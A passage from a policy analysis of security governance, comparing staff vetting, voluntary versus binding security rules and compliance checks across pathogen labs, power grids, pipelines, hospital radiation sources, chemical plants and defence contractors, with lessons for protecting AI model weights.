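Before the draft appeared, representatives of Biosafety Now, a group that wants stronger controls on pathogen research, asked NIH for a wider policy that would apply universally and be enacted in law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). Only a statute could make the policy apply universally. Practitioners have also worried about whom the reform would cover. One specialist quoted by APHL, the association of US public health laboratories, said there were many questions about what it would mean for private industry and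 for public health and clinical laboratories.

### When the threat already has a key

The FBI traced the 2001 spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It concluded that the flask's custodian, the microbiologist Bruce Ivins, had prepared and posted the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not establish the spores' origin on its own.

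If the FBI was right about Ivins, a register of laboratories would not have prevented the attack, because the Army already knew that it had anthrax and that Ivins worked with it. Registration would have sped up the investigation, but investigators would still have had to check what holders told them. The FBI came to believe that one of the samples Ivins submitted to its collection in 2002 was misleading.

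A conventional background check would probably have cleared Ivins as well. The FBI checks people seeking access to select agents for formal events, such as a felony conviction or committal to a mental institution. Ivins had neither when the checks began in 2003, and he kept his access to anthrax until late 2007. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had reviewed his medical records with a judge's permission reported that he had a long history of mental illness and that the Army had missed warning signs. The panel found that this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance had the Army known about it.

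The government responded by requiring employers to look for problems that a database check would miss. Following a presidential order in 2010, new rules in October 2012 created a "Tier 1" of the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. Holders must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour, their own or a colleague's, and they receive annual training on insider threats. The rules also require at least three physical barriers between the agent and the public. A response force must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers can hold an intruder for longer.

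In practice, much of the vetting still follows non-binding advice. The regulation requires a suitability programme but gives the holder considerable freedom to decide what makes someone unsuitable, and the federal document on how to run the programme is guidance. There are good reasons to leave the decision to the holder, since a manager who sees a scientist every day has information that no inspector could collect. But the people deciding may like the scientist, depend on their work or fear a lawsuit. Self-reporting also gives a researcher who expects to lose access for admitting to depression a reason to avoid treatment.

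A current criminal case raises the related question of what an employer should do when a trusted researcher comes under suspicion. Vincent Munster runs the virus ecology section at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, an NIH site in Hamilton, Montana, with BSL-4 facilities. Claude Kwe is a research fellow in his section. On 25 January 2026, customs officers at Detroit airport stopped both men on their return from the Republic of Congo, where there was an mpox outbreak. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan alleges in *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* that the men said a large case contained diagnostic and testing equipment when it held 113 vials. The FBI had tested 20 of the vials by early June. Seventeen contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained only human DNA.

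Prosecutors announced charges of conspiracy to smuggle and of making false statements on 2 June. A grand jury indicted the two men on 20 August, according to *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S*, an article from The Defender, an advocacy outlet hostile to the researchers. The indictment alleges that the men knew the samples needed approval and documents. Both men are presumed innocent.

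The danger to the public appears to have been small, because deactivated virus cannot infect anyone. A dozen scientists interviewed for KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* said any offence seemed to concern paperwork. Several thought the samples were probably for developing diagnostic tests, as the men had reportedly told customs. Some also saw the arrests as part of a political campaign against virologists. But a laboratory that handles Ebola relies on its staff to declare accurately what they are carrying, so a proven lie to customs officers would be a serious matter for anyone deciding who may work there.

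Accounts differ on whether the men kept their access after the airport stop. KFF Health News reports that Munster was locked out of his laboratory soon afterwards, and that an official told a county meeting in July that both men were suspended and barred from the campus. A whistleblower complaint, cited in a May letter by Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana, alleged that Munster and associates were allowed into the laboratories after the stop. Dowd (2026) notes in *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny* that several online claims about the site remain unverified.

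The select agent law does not fully settle what should happen in such a period. Anyone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison is a restricted person and may not have select agents. The charges here carry up to five years, so the August indictment triggered that bar. For nearly seven months before then, any decision to keep the men out depended mainly on officials' judgement. An automatic bar at the first suspicion would be unfair to innocent staff and encourage malicious complaints. An employer could instead suspend access temporarily on full pay and review the case quickly, at relatively little cost.

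Two inquiries may show how NIH handled that judgement. In June the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the agency, in its *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026), whether it had any earlier warning signs about either man and when it learned of the incident. On 15 October the health department's inspector general announced a review of how NIH vets laboratory staff with access to high-risk pathogens, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). Sheehy had asked for such a review in May. The announcement mentions only that members of Congress had raised concerns, and it does not commit the inspector general to examining the airport case.

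### Checks that need a government

A private US employer can check references and monitor its staff, but it generally cannot search the FBI's national fingerprint records unless a law authorises the check, and it has no right to see the terrorist watchlist or intelligence files. The last restriction matters most for the theft of AI weights, because a recruit working for a foreign intelligence service is likely to have good references and no criminal record. Any evidence against them would probably come from another government's target list, an intercepted message or an informant.

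The select agent system gives laboratories indirect access to such information. Under the 2002 Act, the government can refuse access to anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism offences, knowing involvement with a violent organisation or being an agent of a foreign power. The laboratory learns whether the person may have access but doesn't receive the intelligence. The check also works for most foreign nationals, although it excludes most visitors from countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism.

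No equivalent statutory scheme covers everyone who can access AI developers' weights. Some developers have introduced their own screening, but few details are public. Staff at companies with classified government contracts may hold security clearances. Those clearances exist to protect government secrets, however, and an engineer who handles only the company's own model may not need one.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security standards, sets out three ways to fill the gap. One is for the government to extend clearances to AI staff in sensitive jobs even where no federal contract is involved. These staff would undergo a full background investigation, followed by continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases. But only US citizens are eligible, a severe limitation in a field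 that relies heavily on researchers born abroad.

A tailored investigation could cover some foreign nationals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates candidates for security clearances, would run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, and give the company its assessment of the risk. The company would then decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. The agency would need new legal authority and new procedures.

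The lightest option is for companies to submit names and receive a pass or fail. Port workers already undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks, and chemical plants once had to screen staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. Mitch and colleagues report that the chemical scheme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to facilities. The number is small, and suspected links don't prove a plot, but the plants would have struggled to find those people themselves.

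All three options have drawbacks. The clearance agency already had a large backlog in 2025, so adding thousands of AI workers could delay hiring by months. Databases contain errors, and a candidate who fails because of one may never learn why. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application, which complicates vetting there. A statute would need to provide an appeals process and limit how long the government may keep the data.

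Lawmakers would also have to decide who counts as having access. This is fairly simple in a pathogen laboratory, because the agent is in a particular room and the holder can list the people who may enter it. Model weights may be stored in several data centres at once, some of which belong to cloud companies. Administrators at those companies, maintenance contractors and the engineers who write the access software might all be able to copy the weights. Many of these people don't work for the developer, so a vetting rule that covered only its employees would miss them.

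Developers of frontier models are easier to find than a hidden laboratory, because training takes enormous compute and the leading companies advertise their results. The strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe would have developers register their high-risk models, defined by the amount of compute used to train them. The compute threshold would need regular revision. If algorithms kept improving at the pace measured up to 2023, a model trained two years from now could match today's performance with about an eighth of the compute, and its developer might never appear on the register.

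Vetting works best when few people need access. It can identify a known spy or a convicted thief, but it is poor at predicting who will later become resentful, accept a bribe or carelessly copy a file to the wrong server. A developer that lets 2,000 people download its weights is relying on 2,000 such predictions being correct. If only 30 people have access, and each needs a colleague's approval to use it, a single mistake in vetting is much less likely to lead to a theft.

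## Whether organisations adopt security measures when nothing compels them

Even if a site's owners know which attackers to plan for and which staff to trust, they still have to pay for locks, guards and slower working practices. They have their own reasons to do so, since they want to avoid thefts and explosions. Guidance alone can work if those reasons are strong enough. A simple calculation shows when they are likely to be too weak.

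### The owner's calculation

Suppose a security measure costs C. It lowers the chance of a breach by Δp, and a breach would cost the owner L. If a regulator would detect a missing measure with probability q and impose a penalty F, then installing the measure also saves the owner q·F on average. The measure pays for itself if

C ≤ Δp·L + q·F

A breach may also do an amount of harm, E, to other people. Society as a whole gains from the measure if

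C ≤ Δp·(L + E)

In a hypothetical case where the two tests give different results, a measure costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a breach by two percentage points. A breach would cost the owner $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The owner's expected saving is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, so without a penalty it would lose $10 million by installing the measure. The expected saving to society, including the owner, is 2% of $5.5 billion, or $110 million. The expected penalty q·F would have to reach $10 million to change the owner's decision.

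Frequent checks or severe penalties can provide that $10 million. If inspectors would catch a missing measure half the time, a fine of $20 million is enough. If they would catch it one time in fifty, the fine has to be $500 million, as much as the owner would lose in the breach. A fine of $1 million would be too small even if inspectors caught every violation. The government could instead pay half the cost of the measure, or make the owner liable for $500 million of the harm to others, although liability would add little incentive for a company that the breach would bankrupt anyway.

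Guidance can change the owner's estimate of Δp, although it does not appear in either formula. Suppose the measure would lower the risk by four percentage points, but the owner believes it would lower it by only one. The owner then expects to save $5 million when the true expected saving is $20 million, which is enough to cover the cost. A good manual could correct that mistake, and the owner would buy the measure without any inspector. In the original example the owner has made no mistake, so better advice would only confirm its decision not to buy.

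Real managers rarely have such figures, and many of them care about harming people even when the harm costs them nothing. Still, people who set up binding security rules have tended to reason this way. The founders of the seven US regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared had generally concluded that market forces would not produce adequate safeguards. The researchers could not establish which kind of regime gives the best security, because too little data on security performance is public. The cases below have the same limitation, and in most of them something else changed at the same time as the rules.

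### Power grids and pipelines

In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the electricity industry created a body to run them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Power companies had reason to cooperate, since a failure at one can spread to its neighbours. But each company paid for its own precautions while its neighbours shared the benefit. According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards, and NERC, which could not enforce them, asked Congress for the power to do so.

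On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint investigation by the two governments traced the failure to Ohio, where a power company had let trees grow into its high-voltage lines and its operators had not noticed that their control-room alarms had stopped working. The investigators also found several violations of NERC's voluntary standards. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards enforceable, and from 2007 a company could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

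The absence of another blackout on the scale of 2003's in North America is weak evidence that the penalties work. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart, so a decade or two without one would not have been surprising under voluntary standards. The 2003 failure also gave every power company a strong reason to trim its trees. And in September 2011, with the binding standards in force, a cascading failure cut off some 2.7 million customers in the south-west. The stronger evidence comes from the voluntary period, when the industry had written standards and a shared interest in following them, but its own standards body concluded that this was not enough.

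Pipeline security followed a similar course, but its regulator, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), already had the power to issue binding orders. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines until 2021. GAO reported in December 2018 that the number of TSA staff working on pipelines had varied between one and 14 since 2010. The guidelines asked operators to identify their own critical facilities and give them stronger protection. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most important had told the agency that they had no critical facilities.

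Before a ransomware attack in 2021, Colonial Pipeline put off a voluntary review of its cyber defences by the Transportation Security Administration, citing the pandemic and an office move. The company carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it shut down its main pipeline after criminals encrypted some of its business computers. They had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days. By then, drivers across the south-east were queueing for petrol.

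Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack in May 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents and appoint a security coordinator. In July it added a list of compulsory technical measures. Operators complained that some of these did not suit industrial equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote the order to specify the results it wanted. Nobody has published a measure of pipeline security that allows a comparison of the years before and after the orders, and operators would probably have spent more on security after the attack even without them.

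The Colonial attack is also a poor example of an incentive problem. Closing the unused account or adding a second login step would have cost very little, and the company stood to lose many millions of dollars, so probably nobody at Colonial had noticed the account. An outside review might have found it, with or without the threat of a fine. But a company can keep postponing a review that it isn't required to have.

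### Free security for hospitals

Hospitals provide a closer test of whether owners refuse security because of its price, since the government offered to pay nearly all of it. Some machines for treating blood and cancer contain enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters the material over a wide area. In 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, began offering cameras, alarms, iris scanners and stronger doors to hospitals that had such machines. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012) reports that NNSA paid the full cost of installation, about $318,000 per site on average, and covered maintenance for three to five years. After that the hospital had to pay roughly $10,000 a year.

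Fourteen facilities declined to join NNSA's security programme. Together they held over 41,000 curies of high-risk material, while a single blood irradiator might hold 1,500. Four were in large urban areas that NNSA considered high-risk. Managers at nine wanted no help from NNSA, three would not accept the full set of equipment, and the other two were facing bankruptcy or planning to have their sources removed. One hospital, which the city's police regarded as a high-risk site, told GAO that it was under too much budget pressure to justify the upkeep. A blood bank wanted to wait until it moved to a new building, which it expected to do within three years. Its staff agreed with GAO's auditors that the irradiator was vulnerable, and the blood bank joined the programme after GAO contacted NNSA about it.

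An annual bill of $10,000 is small for a hospital, but the hospital would also bear only a small share of the harm from an attack. It would lose a machine and some of its reputation, while whole districts of the surrounding city could be contaminated. Insurance does little to correct this, because insurers generally exclude or restrict cover for radiological attacks, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). A hospital that refuses the cameras therefore doesn't pay a higher premium for the danger to its neighbours.

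Still, few sites refused. By March 2012 NNSA had upgraded only 321 of about 1,500 sites, but the main constraint was its own budget. It limited publicity to avoid attracting more volunteers than it could fund. Fourteen refusals against 321 completed upgrades would suggest a refusal rate of about 4%, although it is unclear how many sites had received an offer by then. The agreement to maintain the equipment afterwards was not legally binding either, so a hospital could accept the cameras and later fail to maintain them.

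The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already required these hospitals to control access to their sources, and all 26 that GAO visited had undergone inspection. Some had added cameras, better locks and alarms because of the rules. But at one hospital, GAO's auditors found the combination to a lock written on the door frame. At another, which had passed its latest security inspection, an irradiator stood on a wheeled pallet close to a loading dock. A third had given at least 500 people unescorted access to its sources, while a military research site had limited access to four. The NRC's rules set out a general framework and left the choice of measures to hospital staff, many of whom had trained in radiation safety and knew little about security. The free equipment came with a specialist's decision about where to put the cameras, which the binding rule did not provide.

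GAO recommended that the NRC require specific security measures. The NRC improved its training for inspectors and published a guide to best practice, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. By 2024 the NRC had not implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations on radioactive materials. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), which also covers other subjects, found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine most important recommendations since May 2025.

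Much of this dispute is about how to estimate E. When the NRC writes security rules for radioactive materials, it counts deaths and injuries from radiation but not evacuation, clean-up and lost business. Experts expect a dirty bomb to kill few people through radiation, so the NRC leaves out most of the harm. GAO has assumed that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage. The NRC has defended its approach by citing a federal task force's 2018 conclusion that existing measures were adequate and that agencies were already addressing any significant gaps. If GAO is right about the harm, the binding rule requires too little of hospitals because the NRC, like the hospitals, is ignoring most of the cost to other people.

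NNSA has had more success in persuading hospitals to give up caesium altogether. Kristin Hirsch (2025), who directs its Office of Radiological Security, told state regulators that NNSA removes a caesium irradiator free of charge, a service worth about $500,000, and refunds half the price of an X-ray machine to replace it. By July 2025 it had removed, or had contracts to remove, 91% of the country's caesium blood irradiators. The figure had reached 94% by February 2026, according to NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026). Congress has set a goal of removing the rest by the end of 2027, but participation is still voluntary. In July, NNSA (2026) announced that North Dakota had become the 14th state or territory with no high-risk caesium.

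This is the best result for a voluntary programme in any of these industries, and the incentives explain much of it. Accepting a camera adds an expense for a hospital, but giving up its caesium means it no longer has to guard the material or meet the NRC's security requirements. The binding rule therefore makes the voluntary offer more attractive. Take-up is lower where the replacement suits the owner less well. Only 61% of research caesium irradiators were gone or under contract in July 2025, perhaps because scientists are reluctant to change equipment partway through a long series of experiments.

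### The chemical standards and their lapse

Security requirements for the US chemical industry have gone from mandatory to voluntary, the reverse of what happened with grids and pipelines. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the federal rules under which the West Fertilizer Company should have reported its ammonium nitrate, took effect in 2007 and lapsed in July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the programme in its later years and now offers chemical plants only voluntary help.

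The rules applied to sites that held at least a threshold amount of any of more than 300 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage. Sites had to report what they held, and officials then decided which ones were high-risk. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 outcome-based standards on matters such as fences, access control, staff vetting and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a site to correct its failings.

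Inspectors found weaknesses even though every plant on the list knew it would be inspected. CISA officials told GAO about intrusion alarms that were incomplete or unmonitored, poor control over mislabelled hazardous chemicals, and background checks that were missing or unfinished. Some of these problems needed fixing immediately. The findings suggest that a legal duty without inspection would have left gaps, and that advice alone would probably have left more. But the examples come from officials describing their own former programme. GAO could not establish how common the problems were or whether they became rarer over time, because CISA no longer kept its inspection and enforcement records in a usable form.

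The programme lapsed because Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage of its renewal in the Senate just before the summer recess, not because Congress had judged the rules a failure. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew them for two years (Axios, 2023). The companies that had to follow the rules also wanted to keep them. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that industry joined security experts in warning that the lapse left sensitive sites vulnerable.

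Companies can have good reasons to lobby for inspections of their own sites. A company that already spends heavily on security loses little from a rule that requires it, and gains if competitors that spend less have to match it. An attack on any chemical plant would also probably bring harsher rules for all chemical companies. These companies also stood to lose the watchlist checks on their staff.

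CISA immediately lost its power to make sites report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their security plans. Its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explained this and encouraged sites to keep their measures in place. The union representing the programme's roughly 100 inspectors told Bloomberg Government that its members had switched to a voluntary programme (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*). In late August 2023 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that the risk was growing every day (Bloomberg Law, *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023).

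Three years after the programme lapsed, nobody knows whether plants have let their security decline. As of June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and without the reporting requirement it cannot identify which sites are now high-risk. Private-sector representatives have told the agency that the lapse poses a significant risk. GAO interviewed six companies and three trade associations. The group was small, was not chosen at random and had supported the programme, and companies that had cut their security would have been unlikely to volunteer.

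Much of the physical security has probably survived so far. A company that has already paid for a fence saves little by taking it down, and for the first year or two many companies must have expected Congress to restore the rules. Any decline should appear first in measures with running costs, such as monitoring alarms, training staff and replacing worn-out equipment. Plants that were built or started holding dangerous chemicals since 2023 never had to write a security plan. Surveying them would be more informative than revisiting the large companies that helped design the old system.

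The lapse certainly ended one safeguard, the vetting of staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. CISA was continuously screening about 500,000 people when its authority expired. In a letter responding to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security reported 13 watchlist matches over the life of the scheme. The scheme cost CISA about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what the plants spent on submitting names. Even so, about a dollar per person per year is cheap compared with almost any other security measure. The companies GAO interviewed named the loss of vetting as their most serious problem.

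GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to vet people voluntarily. The department refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and argued that its existing voluntary help was enough. The resource problem is real, since CISA could not predict how many of the 45,000 sites would apply. But the refusal leaves plants that would pay to vet their staff with no CISA scheme to join. Penalising plants for having unvetted staff would achieve nothing unless the government also agreed to check the names of those staff.

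CISA's voluntary programme, ChemLock, has also shrunk. It began as a pilot in 2021 and grew after the rules lapsed, offering free site assessments, exercises and training to any facility with dangerous chemicals. In principle it could reach far more sites than the 3,200 the rules had covered. But CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, as part of wider federal job cuts. The agency has since stopped most on-site assessments and no longer sends former inspectors to help individual plants. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut a further $40 million and 178 posts from the old regulatory programme on the ground that it had expired, according to a passage quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog.

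These cuts make the lapse harder to interpret. Comparing chemical security in 2023 and 2026 would measure the combined effect of losing the rules and losing three-quarters of the staff who offered advice. A well-funded voluntary programme might have done better. But the lapse probably made the cuts easier, because an agency can more easily justify keeping its inspectors when it has a legal duty to inspect 3,200 sites than when it only offers optional visits.

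The companies also told GAO that they missed their former contacts at CISA, who knew each plant well and with whom managers had felt able to discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. When an illegal campfire outside one site spread to its perimeter fence, the site's contact brought together the police, firefighters, social services and the railway company that owned the neighbouring land. At least some of these companies were more open with inspectors, rather than more secretive as critics of regulation often fear, perhaps because regular inspections gave both sides years to build trust.

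As of September 2026 the rules were still lapsed, and no federal vetting scheme had replaced them. CISA drafted a new assessment of risks to the chemical industry in February 2025, but the administration put it on hold while reviewing its wider policy on critical infrastructure. The last completed assessment dates from 2015.

### What the chemical industry did by itself

Long before CFATS, US chemical companies tried to police their own safety and pollution. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

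Responsible Care is useful evidence because researchers could measure its results. US law requires many industrial plants to report their toxic emissions each year, whereas security failures usually leave no such record. The programme was also close to a pure test of promises without penalties. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and that no outside body had to verify the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

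There were reasonable arguments that voluntary codes would work anyway. Chief executives who met regularly might shame the laggards, new norms might spread, and companies could learn cheaper ways to cut waste from one another. But King and Lenox raised two familiar problems. Dirty companies might join to hide among clean ones, and members might adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. A shared label could even make matters worse, because outsiders would find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. Cunningham (1994) had identified similar collective-action problems several years earlier in an Australian study, *Policing Pollution*.

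King and Lenox's results, published in 2000, favoured the pessimists. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later reported that members performed worse than non-members and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. The worse performance might only mean that the companies that polluted most had the most reason to join. The slower improvement is stronger evidence against the programme, though members' plants might also have been harder to clean up.

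Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to resolve that ambiguity in 2013. They compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001, and corrected statistically for companies having chosen whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a separate study, however, the same researchers found that membership reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. Under the same codes, companies seem to have worked harder to prevent accidents, which can destroy their own equipment and injure their own workers, than to cut routine emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours.

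The industry then changed the programme. Its representatives told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that they had introduced a compulsory security programme for members, with third-party verification. The association later extended outside checks to the rest of Responsible Care and created a way to discipline members that did not comply. King writes in the Tuck School of Business article that participants became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and he credits the changes with a positive effect. He also says his own research helped bring them about, so he is not a neutral judge of their success. His co-author Michael Lenox acknowledged in 2002 that outside pressure and more efficient production were reducing the industry's pollution over the same period.

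Even a well-enforced industry code binds only members. A company can leave the association, or never join, and still benefit from the better reputation that its competitors earned by complying. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, found that such codes appear mainly in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. Companies in those industries use the codes to protect a shared reputation, and the measures that make them look safe only partly overlap with those that make them safe.

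### When voluntary adoption works

Voluntary measures work best when the owner would bear most of the loss. In the Tuck School of Business article, King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who limited their own catches and earned more because the fish they left produced the next year's stock. Similarly, a laboratory has a strong incentive to protect its staff from infection, and an AI developer has one to protect weights that its competitors would like to copy. The owner loses this incentive once the remaining risk falls mainly on outsiders, which for the most dangerous materials can happen long before the site is secure.

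Peers can sometimes penalise a member that falls short, if they can see what each member is doing and have something to withhold. US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its own critical assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could be firm with its members partly because a regulator could act on its findings. An association without a regulator behind it has to punish its paying members itself, and competition law may limit the penalties it can impose. Card brands face a similar conflict of interest when shops neglect payment security.

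The threat of regulation can also persuade companies to act, if they believe it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. A government can weaken that temptation by setting a date, saying what it will measure and making clear that the companies that have done least will face the strictest rules. A vague threat is much less effective. TSA could issue binding orders to pipeline operators from 2001, but for almost twenty years it gave them little reason to expect any.

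## Checking that the measures are in place

A company that has promised or been ordered to install a safeguard may not have done so, or the safeguard may have broken since. The cheapest check is self-attestation, in which the organisation states that it meets a standard. In a third-party audit, an outside body other than the regulator does the checking, often at the organisation's expense. An inspection is a check by a public authority with a legal right of entry. In a live test, someone plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards.

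Suppose a laboratory's intruder alarm still lights up at the door but no longer sounds in the guardroom. Self-attestation reveals the fault only if the staff know about it and admit it. An auditor will find it by opening the door and telephoning the guardroom, but not by reading the maintenance contract. An inspector can run the same check without an invitation and can order a repair. A live test would also find the fault. Once the alarm was working, another test would show whether the guards come, how quickly, and whether they go to the right door.

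### Defence contractors who grade themselves

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. Since 2016 it has required those companies to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The requirements come from SP 800-171, another NIST publication, and were binding from the start because they were a term of the contract. But the department mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. Some had not set up a second login step or required strong passwords.

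Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework, and in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies complained that the first version was too complicated and too expensive, so the department simplified it in 2021 and issued the final rule in October 2024. CMMC mainly checks that companies have existing security measures in place, and adds few new ones. It has three levels, depending on how sensitive the information is. At Level 1, a company assesses itself each year against 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, it must meet all 110 requirements, and either the company or an accredited outside firm assesses this every three years. At Level 3, the government's own assessors check 24 further requirements. At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

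Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a routine condition of Level 2 contracts, but the Department of Defense suspended it on 13 July 2026. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* bars programme managers from asking for outside or Level 3 assessments during the suspension and tells them to have those conditions removed from existing contracts. The 110 requirements still apply, and the government still carries out selected assessments. The suspension was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about the programme in Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

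The department's main reason was cost. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had complained of bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor, and that some were thinking of leaving defence work. But the estimates the department cited, from the federal Small Business Administration, suggest that the outside assessment accounts for only about 35% of the expense. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives them as $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. Companies that responded to the department's review frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems and paperwork, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security company Hive Systems. Much of that is the cost of meeting requirements that have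 applied to contractors for a decade. If outside assessments made companies pay it for the first time, the complaints are partly evidence that self-assessment had not been working.

The shortage of assessors was a more practical objection. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. By December 2025 the accreditation body had authorised 92 firms to do these assessments. If every company were assessed once every three years, each firm would have to complete about 278 assessments a year, more than one every working day. The department had planned a gradual start and more firms were applying, but GAO found that the department had not documented how it would cope with too few assessors.

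The department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists clearer marking of sensitive information and a narrower restart of Phase 2 among the options, none of which the department had approved by the end of October. In a survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, and its respondents may be unusually keen on them. Many small companies also still had a customer demanding the certificate, which helps to explain the 78%. Only 23% of the large contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their suppliers.

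### What a score of 110 means

Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a company at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet. It loses five if the failure could let an attacker significantly exploit the network or take sensitive data out of it. A company that met none of the requirements would score −203. Companies must also have a written security plan, because the assessor cannot complete the assessment without one.

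Take an imaginary machine shop that makes aircraft parts and has met most of the requirements, with these exceptions:

| What the shop has not done | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Scan its systems regularly for known vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Require a second login step for ordinary staff (administrators and remote users have it) | 3 |
| Use encryption that the government has validated (its existing encryption is unvalidated) | 3 |
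| Limit each employee's access to what the job needs | 3 |
| Meet six minor requirements worth one point each | 6 |

The shop loses 20 points and scores 90, just above the minimum passing score of 88 given in the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*. A score of 88 only qualifies a company for a conditional certificate while it fixes what remains, and a second test also applies. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* explains that a company generally cannot leave any requirement worth more than one point for later. The main exception is for unvalidated encryption. The shop must therefore start scanning, extend the second login step and restrict access before it can get even the conditional certificate. Those fixes would raise its score to 101, and it would then have 180 days to deal with the encryption and the minor items. The second test is sensible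 because without it a company could make up for a serious weakness by meeting many minor requirements.

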